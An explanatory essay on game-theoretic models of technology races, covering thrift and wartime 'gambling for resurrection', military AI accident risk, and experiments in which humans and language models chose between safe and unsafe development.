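# Risk-taking by the trailing side in a technology race, and which rival to help with safety

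## Technology races, safety costs and the idea of gambling for resurrection

A technology race is a contest in which the side that first builds or fields a new system gains a large advantage. Economists were modelling such races by the end of the 1970s, mostly with firms chasing a patent, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competition among AI developers, builds on that work. In much of the patent literature, the waste is the money that losing firms spend on research that wins them nothing. Races between states can do more harm. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied races in which a side that hurries may cause a shared disaster, an accident or loss of control that harms both rivals, whoever causes it.

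Military AI offers plausible examples. A system that analyses intelligence might wrongly conclude that an attack is imminent and recommend striking first. An autonomous system might malfunction and interfere with the other side's nuclear command network, leaving that government minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) attributes the second worry to Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University; Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. According to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for incidents. But Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither step restricts what the two countries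 build or includes any means of verification.

Suppose one country (the leader) is ahead of another (the laggard) in a technology race, and its government fears that the laggard will field military AI before it is safe. The leader has better ways of testing and controlling these systems and must decide whether to share some of them. An accident would hurt both countries, which is a reason to share, and there is a precedent in the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War (Ding, *Keep your enemies safer*, 2024). But the laggard might respond by fielding its weapons sooner, or by fielding bolder versions of them. The effect of helping depends largely on why the laggard was going to take the risk. One explanation is gambling for resurrection, which means taking a risk one would normally refuse because the safe course leads to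 near-certain defeat.

### Insolvent banks and losing wars

Economists applied the phrase "gambling for resurrection" to the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, of the 1980s. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, trace the trouble to a surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981, which wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. In 1981 some 85 per cent of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts had negative earnings. Regulators closed or merged only some of the worst and let many insolvent ones stay open. The owners of an insolvent thrift had nothing left to lose. A risky investment might make the thrift solvent again, and if it failed, the federal insurance fund, backed by taxpayers, would cover the extra loss.

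A hypothetical example shows why the owners of an insolvent thrift are tempted to gamble. The thrift owes its depositors $100 million and holds assets worth $90 million. If it does nothing, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $10 million. Suppose the owners instead put all the assets into a venture with a one-in-ten chance of raising their value to $150 million and a nine-in-ten chance of cutting it to $60 million. The assets would then be worth $69 million on average, a loss of $21 million. But the owners would gain $5 million on average (a tenth of the $50 million surplus), while the insurer's expected payout would rise from $10 million to $36 million.

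The actual cost grew quickly too. In late 1985 the chief thrift regulator told Congress that the insurance fund needed another $14–15 billion; by 1989 the liabilities had reached $200 billion. Romer and Weingast think gambling may well explain most of the growth, and they blame Congress for letting the gambling continue, since legislators gave the fund too little money to close insolvent thrifts. The worst forecasts, above $300 billion, proved too high. An audit cited in the official history by the FDIC, the federal insurer of bank deposits, put the total cost at $160.1 billion.

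*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers two periods that include financial crises, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and finds mostly the opposite of gambling. Distressed banks slowed their lending, issued new shares and cut dividends. This may be compatible with the argument about thrifts, which applies to owners with no capital left in the business. A distressed bank can still be solvent, in which case its owners have capital to protect.

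Political scientists applied the idea to war. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) starts from the fact that a head of government knows far more about a foreign conflict than voters do. Voters cannot tell whether a decision to fight was sensible when it was made, so they have to judge by the outcome and remove leaders who do badly. That threat discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, since stopping now means losing office. As a result, a war continues that well-informed voters would have ended.

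In Downs and Rocke's account, the temptation to gamble comes from what voters cannot see. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that it can also arise when everyone has full information. In their model, the result of a war is scored from 0 to 1, and the ruler's support rises with the score. The ruler stays in office if more than half of the people whose backing matters are in favour. With 200 such people, a ruler facing a certain result of 0.3 has about a 0.2 per cent chance of survival. An even bet between 0 and 0.6 has the same average but raises that chance to about 46 per cent. A ruler who is winning does better to avoid the gamble, since a certain 0.7 means almost certain survival and an even bet between 0.4 and 1 cuts the chance to roughly 54 per cent. The model therefore explains risk-taking by the ruler's position, without assuming a reckless character. Goemans and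 Fey's historical case is Germany at the end of 1916, whose political leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war.

### Gambles that endanger the rival as well

A technology race differs from these cases in who gets hurt. Goemans and Fey's gambles only widen the range of results. The two countries are dividing something of fixed size, so a bet that leaves one side's average share unchanged leaves the other's unchanged too. The thrift owners harmed the insurer, but the value of their own stake could not fall below zero. A laggard that rushes an unsafe weapon into service risks a result in which it and its rival both lose nearly everything.

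*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar distinction in investment theory. The usual models limit a firm's loss to the money it sank into the project. The paper instead models a race for very powerful AI in which a catastrophe would hit all the players, and their losses are not limited to what they invested.

This weakens the comparison with the thrifts, because a state that is losing a race usually still has a lot to lose and will gamble only if it thinks defeat is bad enough compared with the disaster. It also gives the leader a selfish reason to care how safe its rival's systems are. That reason largely disappears if an accident would harm mainly the side that causes it. Stafford and colleagues, who also analyze this private kind of risk, give the example of the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation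 accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people but did not endanger Germany or Japan.

### The simplest race game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work on AI races builds on. It allows any number of teams, but two are enough here. Each side has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety slows a side down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the side with the higher score wins. The winner then builds its system, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The loser builds nothing, so only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster.

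The payoffs run from 0 to 1. A disaster gives both sides 0. If the winner's system works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how bad a rival's victory is for a side, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as the shared disaster).

Here is one round with invented numbers. The leader has a capability of 1.2 and the laggard 0.8, so the gap is 0.4. Enmity is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.3. The table shows two choices the laggard might make.

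| Laggard's safety | Laggard's score | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Leader | 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Laggard | 60% | 0.16 | 0.40 |

If the laggard is careful, it loses the race but has a 90 per cent chance of living under a successful rival. That outcome is worth 0.4 to it, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it lowers its safety to 0.4, it wins the race and has a 40 per cent chance of collecting the full prize, which raises its expected payoff by 0.04 to 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from 10 to 60 per cent. The leader could then lower its own safety a little and win after all, and the laggard could respond in turn. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

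Enmity measures how bad defeat is compared with the disaster, not how much a government hates its rival. It therefore falls when a government comes to fear the disaster more, even if it likes its rival no better. A newer paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), gives a safe win the value 1 and a safe loss the value 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. It sets no upper limit on *C*, the cost of losing control of the technology, and presents this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. Much of the difference is a change of scale. If a catastrophe is worth −*C*, rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 gives an enmity of *e* = *W* / (1 + *C*). When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1), enmity is 0.5. If the catastrophe is four times as bad, enmity is 0.2. The real change is that a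 state can only race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause completely.

Armstrong and colleagues, like Stafford and colleagues, exclude enmity above 1, which would mean a government preferred the shared disaster to its rival's victory. This seems reasonable for most pairs of states, but it might not fit a regime that expects to be destroyed if it loses.

### What safety costs, and what assurance methods are

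All of this depends on a safety-performance trade-off, meaning that a more capable or faster system is also more likely to cause a disaster. In the game above, gaining a tenth of a point of safety always lowers the score by a tenth of a point. Other models represent the trade-off differently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety takes time, because two firms each choose a speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate, and the danger begins once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Stafford and colleagues let each side choose which version of a technology to field. The most capable version it can build has the highest chance of disaster, which they call the full implementation risk. A version one step below that is safer but less likely to win.

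The trade-off is not inevitable. Buyers of driverless cars want them to be both safe and capable, so a manufacturer may give up little by making them safe. The trade-off is common with weapons, however. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could use them even if communications broke down, although he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

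Assurance methods are techniques for showing that a system is safe and keeping it safe, such as testing, verification, monitoring and fail-safe controls. An old example is the permissive action link, a lock that disables a nuclear warhead until the operator enters a secret code. The drawback is that the weapon is useless if the code does not arrive. Similarly, an autonomous weapon reacts more slowly with a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out.

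Testing a system before it enters service takes months, a delay that matters to a side in a hurry. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, listing test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". A memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what its makers intend. The United States is hardly behind in AI, so a country does not have to be losing the race to be impatient with safety.

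Sharing a method can create its own risks. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), for example, rivals might leak national secrets if they work together on tests for whether an AI model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### Three things that "cheaper safety" can mean

A government that offers safety help wants to make safety cheaper for the other side. "Cheaper" can refer to three different changes, and the formal models do not all represent the same one.

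A side might lose less speed for each unit of safety, for example if a testing programme that took six months now takes six weeks and catches the same faults. In the race game, the score would then become *c* − *ks*, with *k* below 1. At *k* = 0.5, the leader's safety level of 0.9 would lower its score by 0.45 points instead of 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues do not use *k*, but raising the ceiling on capability in their model, *μ*, has the same effect as lowering *k*. Each team's capability is set by chance between 0 and *μ*. Dividing every score by *μ* does not change who wins, and it turns *c* − *s* into *c*/*μ* − *s*/*μ*. When *μ* is high, safety therefore reduces a team's score only slightly relative to the differences in skill between teams or, as they put it, a team gains very little by skimping on precautions.

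Making safety easier can also mean lowering the chance of disaster at a given capability. For example, if engineers find out why a targeting system misreads civilian vehicles and fix it, the same weapon, fielded on the same day, is less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues study this change as a fall in the full implementation risk, say from 20 to 10 per cent. In the race game, the same halving would cut the chance of disaster at a safety level of 0.7 from 30 to 15 per cent. Being bold becomes less dangerous, though no one becomes faster, and a side that held back its most capable system because of the danger has less reason to do so.

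In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model rivals who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. More performance makes a system harder to keep safe, to a degree that the model can vary. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power a side devotes to them, and that doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. A side that puts 36 units into safety and 4 into performance then has a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If the price halves, the same budget buys 80 units instead of 40. Putting all the extra units into safety lowers the chance of disaster to about 19 per cent, while putting them all into performance raises it to about 53 per cent. Doubling the computing power for both leaves the chance at 25 per cent and makes the system about two-fifths more capable.

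Giving a rival a better testing method therefore has a very different effect from giving it chips. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, the method would raise the amount of safety that each unit of computing power produces. Chips lower the price of computing power for every purpose, and the recipient decides how to use them.

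## Working out whether the trailing side will gamble or give up

A laggard that expects to lose might gamble, hold back and keep learning, or leave the race. Stafford and colleagues built their model to find out when a state fields a technology before it knows how to do so safely. In their model, unlike in the simplest race game, a laggard can cause a disaster without ever getting ahead.

### A race with three levels of knowledge

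Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can field any version of the technology up to that level. Higher versions are more capable. At the start of each round, both states see both levels, and each decides whether to wait or field a version, without knowing the other's choice. If the round produces no winner and no disaster, each state has a fixed chance, *α*, of moving up a level before the next round.

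Fielding a technology includes using it as well as building it. In one of the paper's examples, a state designs a new kind of autonomous drone swarm, mass-produces it and threatens a rival with it. The attempt might give the state the advantage it wants or cause a shared disaster. It might also achieve nothing, perhaps because the drones have a design flaw or the rival refuses to back down, in which case the race continues.

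The chance of disaster depends on how far a state stays below the limit of its knowledge. At the limit it faces the full implementation risk, *δ*0, and one level below it faces a smaller risk, *δ*1. The chance that an attempt fails harmlessly is *σ*1 for version 1 and a smaller number, *σ*2, for version 2. A state that reaches level 3, which represents mastery, can neither fail nor cause a disaster, so the race ends safely.

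The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster gives both sides −1. Each payoff is 1 less than in the simplest race game, so enmity means the same thing in both games.

Suppose that the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The leader can field version 1 at the low risk *δ*1, because it knows more than it is using. The laggard can also field version 1, but that is the most advanced version it can field, so it faces the higher risk *δ*0. If it waited until it reached level 2, it could field version 1 at *δ*1, but the leader may have won by then.

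### The laggard's bet

A one-shot version makes this decision easier to follow. It is a simplification that does not appear in Stafford and colleagues' paper. Suppose the leader is certain to win unless the laggard acts now, and the laggard has time for a single attempt. Waiting gives it −*e*. The attempt causes a disaster with probability *δ*0, which is worth −1. It fails harmlessly with probability *σ*1, after which the leader wins and the laggard gets −*e*. Otherwise it succeeds, which is worth 0. The expected payoff from gambling is therefore −*δ*0 − *σ*1*e*, and this is better than −*e* when

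*e*(1 − *σ*1) > *δ*0.

The table sets the full implementation risk at 0.11, a value Stafford and colleagues use in one of their examples, and *σ*1 at 0.86.

| Enmity | *e*(1 − *σ*1) | *δ*0 | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from gambling | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.11 | −0.900 | −0.884 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.11 | −0.500 | −0.540 | Wait |

The laggard switches from waiting to gambling at an enmity of about 0.79 (0.11 divided by 0.14). A fall in *δ*0 can push a cautious laggard past this threshold, which is partly why Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology sometimes makes a race more dangerous.

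The hostile laggard goes ahead even though its attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, a disaster is only slightly worse for it than the defeat it expects anyway. Compared with that defeat, it gains 0.9 if it wins and loses 0.1 if there is a disaster, so it would accept a disaster up to nine times as likely as victory. A laggard with an enmity of 0.5 would go ahead only if a disaster were no more likely than victory.

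This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that waiting means certain defeat. Suppose instead that a laggard that waits has a chance *w* of winning safely later, and keeps that chance if an early attempt fails harmlessly. The condition for gambling becomes (1 − *w*)*e*(1 − *σ*1) > *δ*0. With *w* at 0.25, the left-hand side for the hostile laggard falls from 0.126 to about 0.095, so that laggard waits. A government that thinks it has a one-in-four chance of catching up may therefore wait in a position where it would gamble if it saw no chance.

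### When a close race is the safer one

The full model allows many rounds and lets the leader make choices too. Stafford and colleagues' Proposition 2 compares the overall risk, meaning the chance that the race ever ends in disaster, when there is a gap (levels 2 and 1) and when there is a tie (both at level 2). Which is riskier depends on enmity multiplied by what they call low-tech performance, 1 − *σ*1. The name is slightly misleading, because 1 − *σ*1 is the chance that fielding version 1 ends the race at all, by victory or by disaster. But they hold the risks of disaster fixed when they vary it, so higher performance means a better chance of winning.

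| Enmity × low-tech performance | What the states do | Which is riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold, *τ* | The laggard fields its system without waiting to catch up | The gap |
| Between 2*δ*1 and *τ* | The laggard waits; if it catches up, both sides field the safer version 1 | The tie |
| 2*δ*1 or less | Both sides wait until one of them has mastered the technology | Neither, as there is no risk |

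The lower boundary comes from the same reasoning as the laggard's bet. If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so *w* is one half. The risk of fielding version 1 is *δ*1. Putting these values into the condition for gambling gives *e*(1 − *σ*1) > 2*δ*1.

Stafford and colleagues give a range for *τ* instead of a formula. In the example that the 0.11 came from, *δ*1 is 0.01, *σ*2 is 0.75 and *α* is 0.01, so *τ* is between 0.02 and 0.15. In the full model, with these values and *σ*1 at 0.86, the laggard again starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.79. The one-shot version therefore approximates the full model well here, mainly because knowledge grows so slowly that a laggard who waits has little hope.

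The same calculation shows how large the differences in risk are, which the paper's chart does not. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard fields its system in every round, the leader fields the safer version 1, and the race ends in disaster about 41 per cent of the time. If the laggard had already caught up, the figure would be about 7 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and a tie is only slightly riskier than a gap (6.8 against 6.7 per cent). With these values, at least, a race with a capable and hostile laggard is much more likely to end in disaster than a close race between milder rivals.

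Proposition 2 holds only if the partial risk *δ*1 is low, *δ*0 is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. Stafford and colleagues also assume that both sides feel the same enmity. Where the model allows several equilibria, they study the one with the least risk, so the results describe rivals who manage to settle on the safest stable behaviour. The general pattern still holds when they add more states, remove the perfectly safe third level, or let accidents harm only the side that causes them.

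The laggard is like a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind accepts defeat, and one who is level with the leader has too much to lose by cheating. The runner most likely to cheat is a little behind the leader and has a chance of winning only by cutting a corner. A weak laggard can therefore become more dangerous as it improves, then safer again when it draws level.

### If only the winner can cause a disaster

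Armstrong and colleagues also find that weaker teams take more risks, but in their game this often does no harm. In one version, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of

*s* = *x* / (1 + *e*),

up to a maximum of 1. Take the leader and laggard from the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8 and an enmity of 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the laggard 0.5. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.3, so the leader wins and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. The laggard was ready to accept 50 per cent, but it never gets to build its system.

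The stronger team always wins in this version, because the weaker team never cuts safety enough to make up for its lack of skill. The winner is therefore reckless only when both teams are weak. The average chance of disaster is 33 per cent if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.6, and about 8 per cent if they are spread evenly between 0 and 3.2. The weaker team's gamble causes a disaster only if something outside the model puts that team ahead, such as theft of the leader's work or the leader's decision to stop.

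Roussel and colleagues model a race in which the leader may decide to pause. Two states are competing to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. A state that races instead of pausing is more likely to win, but if it wins it runs the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The winner is decided partly by luck. In one of the model's four situations, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

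In one case worked from their equations, the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good (an enmity of one third). The gap is 0.2 and their measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

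| Choices | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |

If the leader pauses, the laggard does better by racing than by pausing too. The leader still prefers to pause, because it wins 62 per cent of the time and avoids the risk of losing control of its own system. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. This outcome holds when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause.

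This laggard gambles at an enmity of one third, far below the 0.79 in the example from Stafford and colleagues, because its odds are much better. Racing adds 26 percentage points to its chance of winning for a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, while the laggard in that example accepted an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe for a 3 per cent chance of success.

A wider gap makes the laggard in this model more willing to race. At a gap of 0.5, it would win less than 1 per cent of the time if both sides paused, and about 3 per cent of the time if it alone raced. Yet it would race even if a catastrophe were four times as bad as victory is good, because racing can hurt it only if it wins, and it will probably lose. For the same reason, its racing adds less than half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The laggard in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also races whenever the leader holds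 back. It adds no danger until it catches up, because in that model only the most advanced system can cause a disaster.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is reasonable for a race to build one system of overwhelming power, but it seems a poor fit for most military AI. A second-rate early-warning system can raise a false alarm, and a second-rate autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target. Stafford and colleagues' model treats the laggard more realistically for these technologies.

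### Why laggards in patent races drop out

Economists who study patent races often predict that the laggard will give up. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers add uncertainty about how quickly research will succeed. The leader then tries harder than the laggard, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

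*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) explains when a firm that is behind will stay in. If the race is profitable for one firm but not for two, the trailing firm stays only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Otherwise it quits, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because both firms know the leader can afford to carry on.

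One model of a patent race shows how far behind a firm must be before it gives up. Each firm has to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round it can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost, and it sees its rival's move only after the round ends. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, because even a sprint would leave it behind and the leader would then have time to respond. A firm one step behind might draw level by surprise. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3, with the leader one step from the end and the laggard two. The laggard then quits 80 per cent of the time and sprints 20 per cent, while the leader hurries 70 per cent of the time in case the laggard sprints. Secrecy keeps laggards in the race, since half the lead would be enough to make them quit if firms could see each other's moves twice as quickly.

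These results are mostly about effort, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea of a desperate laggard. A firm can spend less than its rival while taking bigger risks with what it spends. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson study players who choose how much risk to take. They find that patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

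*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models both gambling and giving up. Each competitor pays a running cost to stay in the race and can either make steady progress or try a risky move, which could move it forward or set it back. While the gap is moderate, the laggard always takes the risky move, even if it does worse on average than steady progress. If the gap grows past a certain limit, the same laggard drops out.

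The gap at which the trailing side gives up widens as the prize grows relative to the running cost, with no upper bound. A firm leaves a patent race to save money, but a government that thinks its security is at stake may keep going at almost any gap. Stafford and colleagues leave the cost of research out of their model, and say it is hard to find a historical case where research made an arms competition too expensive to sustain. They expect that in a race where the laggard can give up, corner-cutting would be worst around the point where it does.

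Liu's model probably exaggerates how readily a state would gamble, because it leaves out the risk of a disaster that harms both sides. In the model, a risky move can set back only the side that makes it, so the trailing side takes the risk however low its average return.

It is also easy to write off a laggard too early. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up dramatically. Celera, which had started as the underdog, still completed a draft in 2000 and, in Doraszelski's account, beat the project. The models of the time could not explain this, because in them the laggard either gave way or gained no lasting advantage from what it had learned.

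### What an assessor has to estimate

A government trying to predict a laggard's behaviour needs to estimate the laggard's enmity in the race for that specific technology. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. But even a hostile state may have low enmity in a particular race if it could bear losing. Most states that fall behind in one technology can put their money into another. Evidence that the laggard's leaders take the risk of accidental war seriously also points to low enmity.

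The assessor also needs to know what the laggard could achieve with the system it has now, which the size of the gap doesn't show. A country whose AI models are two years behind might still have a drone swarm good enough to win a particular crisis, depending on its rival's defences and resolve, while a country only months behind might have nothing that works. Small errors in estimating the laggard's chance of success can change the prediction. In the one-shot example, cutting that chance from 3 to 1 per cent, with the same 11 per cent risk of disaster, raises the enmity needed for a gamble from 0.79 to 0.92, so the laggard with an enmity of 0.9 would wait. No intelligence service can measure a rival's chances that finely, so near the threshold the assessor can only say that the laggard could go either way.

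Whether the laggard gambles or gives up ultimately depends on what it believes about its position, and it may be wrong. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may concede. Their model therefore does not settle in general whether revealing capabilities makes a race safer, since the two sides may discover that they are far apart or that they are close. Beliefs may matter even when nobody enjoys taking risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices partly to the fear of falling behind. In the example above, a laggard that has one chance in four of catching up but believes it has none will gamble. Its leaders' confidence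 in their own weapon also matters, because they will weigh the risk of disaster they believe in, whatever the leading side's engineers think it is.

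## Checking the prediction against experiments, contests and past arms races

If the models are right, a side that is slightly behind should take more risks than the leader, while a side that is far behind may see no point in taking risks. Nobody can run an experiment on rival states, but Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested part of this prediction on people. Their July 2026 paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, describes an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played two companies racing to develop a technology.

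### A race between pairs of strangers

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in the round itself. Against a Safe rival, for example, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a Safe move earned 1.

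Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair's group.

These rules give a laggard a strong reason to take risks. Suppose the maximum is 90 per cent and, after eight rounds, one player has chosen Unsafe once and the other never has. The gap is half a step. The ninth round is the last, and the leader plays Safe. A laggard who also plays Safe loses the race and keeps 8.6 points. One who plays Unsafe draws level and can expect 54 points, after allowing for a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The leader's choice is harder. Playing Unsafe is worth about 89 points whatever the laggard does, while playing Safe is worth 99 if the laggard plays Safe and 54 if not. Playing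 Safe is therefore the better choice only for a leader who is nearly 80 per cent sure that the laggard will do the same. The real players had less information, because they did not know which round would be the last.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and a player's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. In a third group, whose maximum risk was 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two.

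The finding in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a one-step lead lowers the chance from 50 to about 43 per cent. Building that lead takes at least two rounds. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the lead made no difference, was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round, the effect shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

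The direction of the effect also depends on what has just happened. Adding up the published coefficients gives four different effects of being one step further ahead.

| Previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

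The change after a player's own Unsafe move is statistically significant (p = 0.011). It matters a good deal because players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so rounds in which both chose Unsafe were more common than rounds in which both chose Safe. In a simpler analysis averaging over all four situations, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe (+0.106, p < 0.1), possibly just because people who like Unsafe moves get ahead by making them.

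A rival's last move was a better guide to what a player would do next. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's log-odds of choosing it rose by 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. This is roughly the effect of falling two steps behind. But the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (0.282, p = 0.057) in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. Some apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were going to choose Unsafe anyway.

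The experiment also leaves out the feature that matters most in a military race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. A laggard who played Unsafe and still lost suffered no harm from it, much like the trailing state in Roussel and colleagues' model. The results are therefore evidence about whether people hurry when they are behind, but they provide very little evidence about whether a laggard would risk a disaster that could ruin it even if it never got ahead.

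### Language models playing the same game

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. Humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

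For races with three to five players, they also recorded each player's position before every move. Some models received a persona describing the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe.

| Model and persona | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
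| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano behaved as the theory predicts. With a risk-seeking persona, the pattern reversed. Pham and colleagues suspect the cause is the problem already mentioned, in which models that often choose Unsafe end up in front, so the leading group fills with risk-takers. In the human data, too, winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The table is also distorted because everyone starts tied, so every opening move counts as a leader's move.

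It isn't clear that the models understood the game, either. The team tested comprehension in detail on a different, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The persona given to a model also affected its play far more than its position in the race did. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. These results are a poor guide to how governments behave, but they are a reason to check an AI system's instructions before using it to simulate a rival.

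### Weightlifters and fund managers

Sport offers larger samples and people who care a lot about winning. Weightlifting is especially useful because lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so a researcher can see how much risk they chose as well as whether the lift succeeded. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts. A heavier weight improves the final score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail.

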